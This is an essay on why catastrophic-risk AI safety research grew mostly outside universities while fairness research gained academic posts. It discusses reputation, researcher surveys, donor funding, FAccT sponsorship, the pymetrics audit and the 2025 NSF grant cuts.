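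### Where did the suspicion come from?

Science fiction made catastrophic AI risk easy to laugh at. Films had shown robots turning on their makers for decades, so anyone who raised a similar possibility sounded as though they had taken the films too seriously. Fairness researchers did not have this problem, because few films dealt with subjects they studied, such as credit scoring.

Some of the suspicion was about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Many early writers on superintelligence expected a "singularity", after which technology would advance too fast to understand. In 2003 even Martin Rees, who later co-founded CSER, compared this belief to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Naomi Saphra later made a similar comparison, telling Transformer that academics felt the kind of suspicion one has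 about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Eliezer Yudkowsky's background did not help the reputation of catastrophic-risk research. He is self-taught, has no degree, and first set up his institute to build a safe superintelligence, not to warn about one. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, which many prominent safety researchers credit with helping to bring them into the field. None of this makes his arguments wrong, but professors often rely on credentials when deciding which unfamiliar ideas to consider.

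The online forums caused a different problem. Yudkowsky's followers gathered on LessWrong, where technical posts on alignment appear alongside posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". David Krueger warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers placed them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are very confident despite knowing very little. Natural language processing researchers also complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" published methods. This complaint is about scholarship rather than strange beliefs, so the newcomers could address it by reading and citing more of the existing literature.

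People also distrusted the donors. In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts reported that half of the AI researchers it surveyed gave human extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance. Some researchers objected that groups promoting effective altruism (EA) had partly funded the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, who had refused to take part because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. Fairness researchers have had a milder version of this problem, because some of their money comes from the companies they study.

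### When did AI researchers' opinions change?

Several surveys have asked AI researchers whether society or the field should give AI safety research more priority than it does now.

| Year of survey | Wanted more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% or 49% |
| 2019 | 68% |
| 2022 | 69% |
| 2023 | 70% |

The 2019 figure comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports 47% for 2016, while AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 49% for that year. The 2023 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Nearly all of the increase came before 2020, so neither ChatGPT nor the public warnings of 2023 can explain it. A difference in how the 2016 and 2019 surveys defined AI safety might explain some of the increase.

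These figures are weak evidence of attitudes to catastrophic-risk research in particular, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its definition included work on making programs easier to understand and policy research on AI's public benefits. In 2023 it added research on bias to the examples it gave some respondents, and this made no significant difference to their answers.

In the 2023 survey, about 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. About 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers therefore took the danger somewhat seriously while thinking that most people who worried about it were confused. A hiring committee with these views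 could easily agree that alignment mattered and still hire someone who worked on another problem.

Natural language processing researchers were also divided before ChatGPT appeared. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison.

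O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 to name in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. One respondent worried about how people use "stupid" AI, not about a rogue machine like HAL 9000 or Skynet.

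But only 4.5% named bias, one of the main subjects of fairness research. Fairness research would also have had trouble if universities accepted only fields whose chief worry most AI researchers shared. Respondents named only their greatest worry, so someone who thought extinction fairly likely might still have named misinformation. The 4,260 were only about 4% of the researchers invited.

### Scandals that came later

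The best-known scandals happened well after fairness research had its conference. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had funded work on AI risk. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Prominent effective altruists condemned the fraud, and defenders of the research pointed out that a donor's crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

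In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it. Critics thought the apology evasive because he did not clearly reject the idea that racial groups differ genetically in intelligence.

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Gender Shades paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader attack in April 2024. They argued that both the people racing to build human-level AI and many of those warning about it belong to a family of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, these movements still rank people by intelligence and neglect the people AI harms today.

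Defenders reply that the article lumps together people who disagree about almost everything, including whether to build such AI at all. They add that a claim's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which fairness researchers could hardly work without. The point about origins answers only part of the criticism, because Gebru and Torres also describe values they think people in these movements hold now.

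None of these events can have caused the original difference between the fields. FAT* was already four years old when FTX collapsed. The scandals may have put some departments off catastrophic-risk research since then, but they did not stop the rapid growth in safety papers at the main AI conferences.

### Cryonics, nanotechnology and the law

After interviewing Frickel for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy, where he looked for lessons in the history of other young fields. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes two that grew very slowly. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can't save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines.

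Advocates of both fields sought publicity before they had done much science, and they disparaged established scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists then tried to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's bylaws to bar cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and asked California's funeral regulator to investigate.

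Catastrophic-risk research had the first two of these features, at least partly. Yudkowsky's fiction and Bostrom's bestseller reached large audiences before the field had many experiments, although Bostrom had also published in philosophy journals. It is also hard to tell AI researchers that their success might kill everyone without seeming to disparage their work. But AI researchers mostly responded with jokes and panel discussions, and nothing as organised as the cryonics boycott seems to have happened.

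Nanotechnology is a closer parallel. When the US government began a large nanotechnology programme, officials largely excluded the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and funded more practical chemistry and materials science. "Nanotechnology" then came to mean mainly this work. "AI safety" has also come to cover a lot of practical research unrelated to extinction. But Drexler remained an outsider in his own subject, whereas Stuart Russell is a leading figure in AI.

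Muehlhauser stresses that these were rough impressions, and that both fields may have struggled simply because scientists doubted their central claims. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person, but AI has improved enormously, which made some of the early warnings about it easier to believe.

Two other cases in the same study suggest that a new field can irritate people in neighbouring fields and still succeed in universities. Bioethicists irritated many doctors by taking over medical ethics, yet the share of American medical schools that required a course in the subject rose from zero in 1972 to 84% in 1984. The founders of law and economics were also tactless. A former dean of Chicago's law school recalled colleagues who would study family law for six weeks and then explain why everything everyone said about it was "100 percent wrong". Law and economics still became one of the most successful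 movements in American law schools.

Both fields had advantages that cryonics lacked. Hospitals and courts wanted advice on medical ethics, and the economists who criticised family law already worked in a law school. Poor relations with established scientists probably harm a field most when it has no jobs or customers to support it, as was true of catastrophic-risk research in its early years.

### Did the reputation come first?

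A field's bad reputation can be both a cause and a result of its absence from universities. For example, a student in 2010 might want to write a thesis on AI catastrophe. The professors she asks turn her down because they think the subject is science fiction, so she joins a non-profit and publishes on a forum. A law professor might then observe that the people worried about AI don't work in the field. That would be accurate, but partly because professors had turned away students like her.

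The 2009 panel gives some reason to think that the reputation came first. Its members were already sceptical before there was much academic research on the subject to exclude, and they were reacting mainly to novels, films and futurists. Having a university post did not fix the reputation either. Bostrom had run an institute at Oxford for eleven years when Etzioni's anonymous Fellow compared him to Trump.

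A bad reputation affected some researchers more than others. Russell already had tenure when he founded his Berkeley centre, in the year of Ng's remark. A student would have been taking a much bigger risk, and may well have chosen another topic without anyone turning her down. Such decisions leave no record, so this effect could be large but almost impossible to measure.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. The field's reputation may have discouraged them from reading about it, or they may have had little interest in reading about it because they saw no danger.

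### What happened after leading scientists endorsed the concern?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio had played down such fears in the 2010s. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

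Catastrophic-risk research still has the support of distinguished computer scientists. Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

If a poor reputation had been the main obstacle, universities should have started hiring after the endorsements. Computer science departments have become more interested in technical AI safety, but demand from chatbot companies may explain that equally well. Research on extinction has gained much less. CSER's recent posts, for example, were temporary and not reserved for work on AI. No department is known to have begun hiring regularly for the subject.

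That counts against reputation as the whole explanation, though three years is a short time in academic hiring. Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements also seem to have done little to change the opinions of ordinary researchers, who make up most of a hiring committee. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers who gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The fall may not mean much, because the 2022 sample was much smaller and answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly moved, but there was no sign of a large shift toward Hinton and Bengio's view.

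## Did catastrophic-risk researchers choose to work outside universities?

Some people worried about AI catastrophe could have had university careers but joined companies or non-profits instead. If enough of them did so by choice, we can infer less about what hiring committees thought of the field from its weak position in universities, because departments can't turn down people who never apply.

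### Reasons to leave, or never to apply

The reason most particular to this field is a belief that little time remains. Someone who began a doctorate in 2023 would typically finish in 2028 or 2029 and might get tenure in about 2035. If they expected AI to match human abilities by 2030, the job they were training for might not matter by the time they got it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that such a person might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

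This reason fits recent recruits better than earlier ones. In the 2010s, catastrophic-risk research was already growing mainly outside universities, even though most AI researchers, including many who worried about catastrophe, thought human-level AI was decades away.

Others complain about slow peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". But other machine learning researchers face the same delay, and they post preprints that their colleagues can read before a conference accepts the paper. Slow review is therefore not much of a reason to avoid submitting at all.

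Computing is expensive too. Training one of the largest models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond any computer science department's budget. The AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary*, which comes from the fairness side, similarly complains that companies control these resources. However, much safety research costs far less. Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples, using OpenAI's service.

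David Krueger, now a professor in Montréal, thinks many researchers believe they must join a company to work on the newest models. Access varies even inside the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Companies also pay far more. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Most of these attractions apply to AI research in general. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every academic offer because OpenAI seemed the best place for the work and San Francisco seemed a good city for a couple to live in. Zellers does not present this as a decision about safety research. Fairness researchers in computer science had similar reasons to leave universities, and some went to companies such as Google. But few companies would pay a law professor to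 write law review articles about hiring software, so legal scholars who studied fairness had less reason to leave.

Company jobs became less attractive to people who wanted to publish, because OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over staff publications from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper cleared might not start the project. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offered more freedom without the slower pace of a university, so people who disliked company rules did not have to become academics.

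### Why they didn't write conference papers

Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, describes urging safety researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They gave three reasons for not doing so:

1. They could already talk to the people they wanted to reach, who were working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
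3. They were busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger replied that strangers might have useful expertise, and that the researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone who knew how. He concluded that donors should perhaps pay only for work that outsiders can follow. Transformer presents the three reasons as typical of researchers outside academia. But Krueger calls the exchange a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common those reasons are.

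Only the last reason is plainly a choice. Doctoral students usually learn to write papers from a supervisor, so someone who could not find anyone to supervise work on AI catastrophe in 2010 might still not have known how to write one in 2023. Researchers could be content to talk to their existing colleagues only because they had already built a community outside universities.

Krueger also suggested, cynically, that not publishing protects a researcher from competition, because newcomers have to come to the researcher for help and more experienced rivals stay away. Commenters objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One thought it more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic publishing because they find it boring.

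Another commenter had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and said the decision was "not even a close call". The commenter was confident that blog posts and conversations had reached far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have. A third replied that publication mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

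Some forum writers had trouble getting academics to take their work seriously. A commenter who had shown LessWrong articles to machine learning researchers reported that the researchers had never heard of the writers and assumed there was a reason for that. Others disagreed about how readily arXiv's moderators accept papers adapted from forum posts. So even people who preferred forums might have met some resistance if they had tried to publish elsewhere.

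### A substitute for the university

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed had often met people from this community, a close-knit group on the edge of academic discussions. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving them large sums, and Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton set out to learn how the group spread its ideas, starting with the fund. Ahmed wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but it grew.

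The resulting study, published in 2024, treats the people involved as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines how they build a community through forums and career advice, make forecasts, write research papers, and run prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. Such observation is a good way to learn how a community works, but we can't learn from it how many members would have preferred to be professors.

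Together, these activities did much of what a university does for a new researcher. Career advisers and campus clubs recruited students, online courses and training programmes such as MATS and ARENA taught them, and forum readers criticised their work. Paul Edwards, who helped to teach a class on human extinction at Stanford, told the Washington Post for a July 2023 article that the forums worked rather like peer review, since authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were, but worried that nobody was checking them with outside experts.

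The community also needed a way to judge people who had no relevant degree. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people once existing members trust them. People can earn that trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, but a job in alignment is not enough. Prize competitions and public forecasts gave unknown people another way to get noticed, because anyone could enter an essay or record a prediction. A student could therefore go from a first reading group to a paid research job without a professor assessing their work.

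Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that early donors had no specialised courses, university programmes or proven successes to help them decide whom to fund. They therefore had little choice but to pay for courses, forums and training themselves. On this account, the field could grow up outside universities without anyone rejecting them.

Ahmed is a critic of the community. According to Princeton CITP, the centre where the study began, Ahmed has a doctorate from Berkeley's School of Information and has worked at the AI Now Institute. Ahmed therefore comes from the kind of institution that hosted fairness research. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, who had collected papers about power in AI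 that their authors were struggling to publish elsewhere. The contributors helped to review each other's papers. Critics of AI had evidently also found some academic venues unwelcoming, and they responded in a somewhat similar way, though within a journal.

### Whom did the donors pay?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had granted $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The July 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News reported that it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent," a total that also covered think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research grants. These two figures must count different grants. Transformer's figure of $205 million covers January 2024 to late 2025.

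None of these totals separates universities from other recipients. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* breaks down grants by subject, based on a forum user's analysis from October 2024. Of $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Both university laboratories and non-profits can build benchmarks, so the breakdown does not show which of them received the money.

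Universities received some of this money. Besides paying for the centre at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy gave Edwards and a colleague more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. In December 2024 it recommended $885,000 for safety research and field-building at the University of Texas at Austin, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*. The grant covered two years, enough to support a few researchers but not to create a permanent post.

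Donors could have bought permanent posts. Suppose a professor costs a university $250,000 a year, including benefits and a little research money, and an endowment pays out 4% of its value each year. One post then needs an endowment of

$250,000 ÷ 0.04 = $6.25 million,

so $205 million would have endowed 32 professorships. But a donor who expects dangerous AI within ten years has little reason to do this. By then each endowment would have paid out only about 40% of the original gift, and the rest would still be in the bank. The donors' beliefs about how much time remained may therefore have mattered as much as the researchers' beliefs.

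When Open Philanthropy began to prioritize AI risk in 2016, it wanted to prepare young people to join the top AI companies and press for change from inside. It saw universities mainly as places to find them. In the year and a half before July 2023, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the US and Europe. Open Philanthropy offered undergraduate leaders of such groups up to $80,000 a year, more than most doctoral students earn, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for the group's expenses.

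Some grants to professors may even have weakened the field's position in universities. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. This probably produced more research, but a professor who is not teaching meets fewer students and creates less demand for courses on the subject.

Fairness research received smaller sums, but they went more directly to universities. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and two other donors created a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI, with centres at MIT and Harvard as its main partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon later promised a combined $20 million for research on fairness. The NSF mostly funds universities, so its money goes almost automatically to professors and their doctoral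 students.

Catastrophic-risk donors later used the same route. Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the community had helped set up NSF grants for AI safety worth about $20 million. A science foundation backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt also funds some safety research, with a focus on academics, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. This money arrived after non-profits and training programmes were well established.

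Jacob Metcalf, the special issue's other editor, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and similar movements spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. If he is right, that is more than the roughly $6.7 million a year that the NSF and Amazon planned to spend on fairness research. Fairness research did not win its university posts by having richer donors.

The donors' choice of recipients probably explains much about where students and junior researchers work, because grants pay for most of them. It explains less about professorships. The NSF did not pay for permanent posts in fairness research either; law schools and information schools did.

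Consistent with this, a rough count from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of these did technical work, roughly a fifth of them in university groups. But the count started from known AI safety organisations, so it missed academics who do such research without using the label. It also included the AI Now Institute, so it was not limited to people who work on catastrophic risk.

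### What did they gain and lose?

Researchers outside universities can work faster and more freely. They can post a result on LessWrong and get detailed criticism within days, and anyone can read the post for free. In principle, a talented student can take part without having attended a prestigious university.

Personal connections help people find work in AI safety. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Universities have their own prejudices about candidates, but they usually advertise their posts. Much of the safety community lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, donors and friends are often the same people. METR, a non-profit that tests companies' models, has hired former employees of those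 companies and people from organisations that fund or recruit for the field. Most of the people Transformer spoke to thought researchers handled these connections in good faith, but the connections still look like conflicts of interest.

A small group of donors and company leaders can also influence what everyone studies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, "misguided". He attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some university researchers had taken up the subject too, partly because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

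Silva and Oduro describe the community as dynamic but insular, with its own vocabulary and sources. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to document their work so that outsiders can check and challenge it, which would reduce the community's reliance on trust and reputation. This would provide some of the protections of academic research without requiring anyone to join a university.

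Relying on a few donors is risky as well. The FTX Future Fund closed when the exchange collapsed, less than a year after it started making grants. Professors with permanent posts might have lost some research money, but they would have kept their salaries. Campos and Schiff suggest that a broader base of support would make the movement more resilient.

Ahmed also complains of poor disclosure and says some people on the forums advised each other not to mention links to effective altruism. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving supports the community that Transformer's article criticises, so the funding is unlikely to have made the criticism harsher.

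### Can choice be told apart from exclusion?

The best evidence would be records of who applied for university posts and who got them, which would help show whether catastrophic-risk researchers mostly chose not to apply or mostly applied and were rejected. Universities don't publish such records. People's own explanations are less reliable, since someone rejected by several departments may later say, and believe, that they stayed out of academia because it was too slow.

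By the early 2020s, technical researchers appear to have been able to choose university careers. Krueger became an assistant professor at Cambridge, and *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes his group there as having seven doctoral students, who worked mostly on aligning AI systems. He then moved to a post in Montréal. Saphra, who works on interpretability, was due to become a professor at Boston University. A well-qualified researcher who joined OpenAI instead probably gave up a reasonable chance of a similar career.

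People who studied extinction had much less to give up by working outside universities, because hardly any department advertised jobs for them. Some departures only looked voluntary. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's governance team left Oxford in 2021 after the philosophy faculty had made it very hard to hire anyone.

The order of events suggests that researchers at first worked outside universities more because they were excluded, or at least had few places to apply, than by choice, and that choice mattered more later. Researchers and donors built their own institutions when universities offered very little. Those institutions made it easier to work without a university, even as computer science departments became more interested in the research.

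Choice and exclusion can also be hard to separate in a single decision. In 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, announced a campus AI safety group and wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". According to the Anchorage Daily News, he meant to protect the group from the "reputational hazards" of a field that some people considered sketchy. The choice was his, but he made it partly because he expected a poor reception. By the following summer, Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular course on alignment, so some professors there might have been more receptive than he feared.

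## How secure is fairness research's place in universities?

Fairness researchers have permanent university posts, a conference and students to teach, and their posts have been fairly safe so far. Their research is less secure. Much of it depends on technology companies for money and access, and in the US on federal grants, neither of which has proved very dependable.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

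In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the Gender Shades paper, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and several others. In it they warned that large language models, which Google was building, used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudices from text on the internet.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment immediately, in December. The company described this as a resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired. Google's head of AI said the paper had ignored relevant research.

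In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents. According to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, Google also reorganised about 100 engineers and put the Ethical AI team under a vice-president. FAccT's organisers published the paper that March. They also suspended Google's sponsorship, Times Higher Education reported.

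Bender had co-written the same paper and kept her professorship. The comparison slightly overstates how well universities protect researchers, because the University of Washington did not sell language models and had no reason to object to the paper. But a university that did object would have needed a long formal process to dismiss a tenured professor, while Google needed only days. A company job could give a fairness researcher good pay and inside knowledge, but the employer decided what could be published. Safety researchers at OpenAI later faced similar controls.

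In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a non-profit, with money from foundations, rather than moving to a university. Fairness research already had other bases of this kind. The Data & Society Research Institute in New York is a non-profit with ten current funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The AI Now Institute started at New York University and later became independent.

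These institutes can criticise companies without their permission, but they can't award doctorates or tenure, and they need foundations to keep funding them. Catastrophic-risk non-profits have the same weakness, though more of them rely on one large donor. The important difference is that a fairness researcher who leaves a non-profit can apply to several kinds of department.

### The pymetrics audit

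The 2021 conference that published Gebru's paper also published a study that Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, had paid for. The company's software gave job applicants short tests and scored how closely the applicants resembled an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics said it checked each scoring model against the four-fifths rule before using it. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and his colleagues examined the code and reported that the software met this standard. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

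In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) used the pymetrics audit paper as their main example of how companies had captured part of FAccT. They objected that the company had set the terms of the audit, though they did not accuse anyone of inventing results. Passing a four-fifths test shows little about whether such software is a fair way to choose staff, and the auditors had agreed not to look much further. Young and colleagues also thought it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if pymetrics had failed.

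They drew a comparison with medicine, where trials funded by drug companies tend to favour the sponsor even when the methods are sound. One reason is selective publication. If ten companies commission audits and only the three that pass allow a paper, all three papers can be accurate and still make the industry look much better than it is. A reviewer can't detect this from any one paper.

FAccT's reviewers had even less information, because they did not see the authors' names and the conference did not yet require authors to fully disclose their funding during review. Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues found at least nine people from technology companies on the larger Steering Committee, and nobody from a civil rights or activist group on the Executive Committee.

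Their claim that pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing is weak, because the company post they cite is dated May 2020, before the audit took place. They also disclosed that they knew the founder of one of pymetrics' competitors socially.

Wilson does not answer these critics by name, but his public account of the audit, *Algorithm Audits*, addresses some of the issues they raise. He says that pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the team would run, that the contract reserved the team's right to publish, and that the company had no part in writing the final report. The team also tested whether someone could trick the company's checks with malicious data, and whether the models used demographic data directly. Wilson posted the contract and the budget online. The audit paper, by Wilson et al. (2021), describes "careful protocols" to protect the auditors' independence.

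This is a good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics could have buried a bad result, but it does little to address the complaint about the audit's question, which was mainly whether the code did what the company said it did. Still, outsiders could not have read the code without the company's consent, so the realistic alternative may have been no code audit.

Young later joined FAccT's Executive Committee, according to a statement of members' interests that FAccT (2022) has since updated. Her paper had argued that critics who take part in the conference help to legitimise it. Taking part also gives them a say in who sponsors it.

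### Who pays for FAccT?

The Executive Committee had already asked for a review of sponsorship. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that the 2022 conference took in $775,000, including $365,000 from sponsors. Companies gave 71% of the sponsorship money and foundations gave the rest.

Registration fees raised only $187,000, while the essential costs of the conference (the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee) came to $336,500. (The review gives a total $50,000 higher than the items it lists.) Sponsors' money also helped pay for $190,000 of travel and accessibility grants, so refusing company money would have made it harder to bring in the activists and poorer scholars whom Young and colleagues wanted at the conference.

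Barocas and Hildebrandt saw problems with turning to foundations instead. Many foundations got their money from the technology industry and invest in its companies. A conference that applied to them would also compete with campaign groups that have fewer funding options.

In 2022 the Steering Committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors, but it accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that members were mostly rejecting whichever companies had been in the news. A quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, whom the review describes as "himself conflicted".

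The review made 22 recommendations, including that members should not vote on their own employers or those employers' direct competitors, that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money, and that the organisers should publish the budget online. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now includes some of these, but not the 20% limit. It states that taking an organisation's money does not imply approval of it, and promises budget details at the conference's town hall meeting and on its Slack channel.

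Under the policy, sponsors pay between $10,000 and $75,000 into a common fund. They have no say over papers, speakers or how the organisers spend the money. The Executive Committee approves each sponsor, and two objections from the Steering Committee force a vote. In return, the largest sponsors get thanks from the stage, a logo in the venue, eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. The contact details probably matter most to universities, because they help companies recruit doctoral students who might otherwise become professors.

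ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists nine sponsors, seven of them technology companies: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. Meta returned three years after the committee had rejected it. The announcement does not give amounts, but the organisers still seem to need company sponsorship.

They also depend on unpaid work. In 2026, FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews for the papers that passed an initial check. It reported that some reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, so the programme chairs had to find emergency replacements.

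### What did the US government cut?

On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities. In the statement, which Eos quotes, the NSF said that projects with "more narrow impact limited to subgroups of people" defined by protected characteristics did not qualify. It named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and misinformation among the subjects of the cancelled awards.

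Much fairness research measures how software treats such subgroups. The Gender Shades study, for example, would have found nothing alarming if it had reported only overall accuracy. A researcher could argue that software which works equally well on every face benefits all Americans, but a programme officer might not accept the argument.

The NSF had cancelled more than 400 grants by the following Monday, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times. Casey Fiesler, an information science professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost one of her three grants, which funded research on teaching people about AI. She had thought it was "totally safe" and received no official explanation, but she suspected it was cancelled because its summary contained the word "misinformation". *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, an early news report in the Indianapolis Business Journal,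 also mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information.

The cuts were political as well as administrative. FASEB's *Washington Update* (2025) notes that many of the cancelled grants appeared in a report Senator Ted Cruz issued in October 2024, and that 12 of the NSF's advisory committees were disbanded the same week. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, welcomed the savings in *Myriad of Cut DEI NSF Grants Includes Millions for AI Racial Equity*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, denied that the changes reflected Congress's priorities in a statement published by the committee's Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards* (2025).

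Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health ended or froze more than 3,800 grants that year, with about $3 billion unspent. *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*, from the conservative news site Campus Reform, puts the NSF's share at $1.1 billion. These totals cover all of science, so they don't show how much fairness research lost, and courts later ordered the government to restore some grants, at least temporarily. The fairness programme that the NSF ran with Amazon was due to last only three years from 2019, so it probably had little left to cut.

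Campus Reform also reports that nearly 90% of the cancelled NSF grants contained words such as "diverse" or "equitable", compared with about half of the grants that survived. Many grants with such words therefore survived, but researchers have noticed the pattern. The NSF's FAQ includes the question "Is there a list of words I should be avoiding?"

Some fairness researchers may respond by describing their work as accuracy or reliability testing. People worried about extinction did something similar when they adopted the phrase "AI safety". The new description may protect fairness researchers' grants, but students who have to present discrimination as a reliability problem may eventually study it that way.

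The government has also reduced its own demand for the research. Besides issuing the order against disparate-impact liability, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and DEI from its guidance on AI risks.

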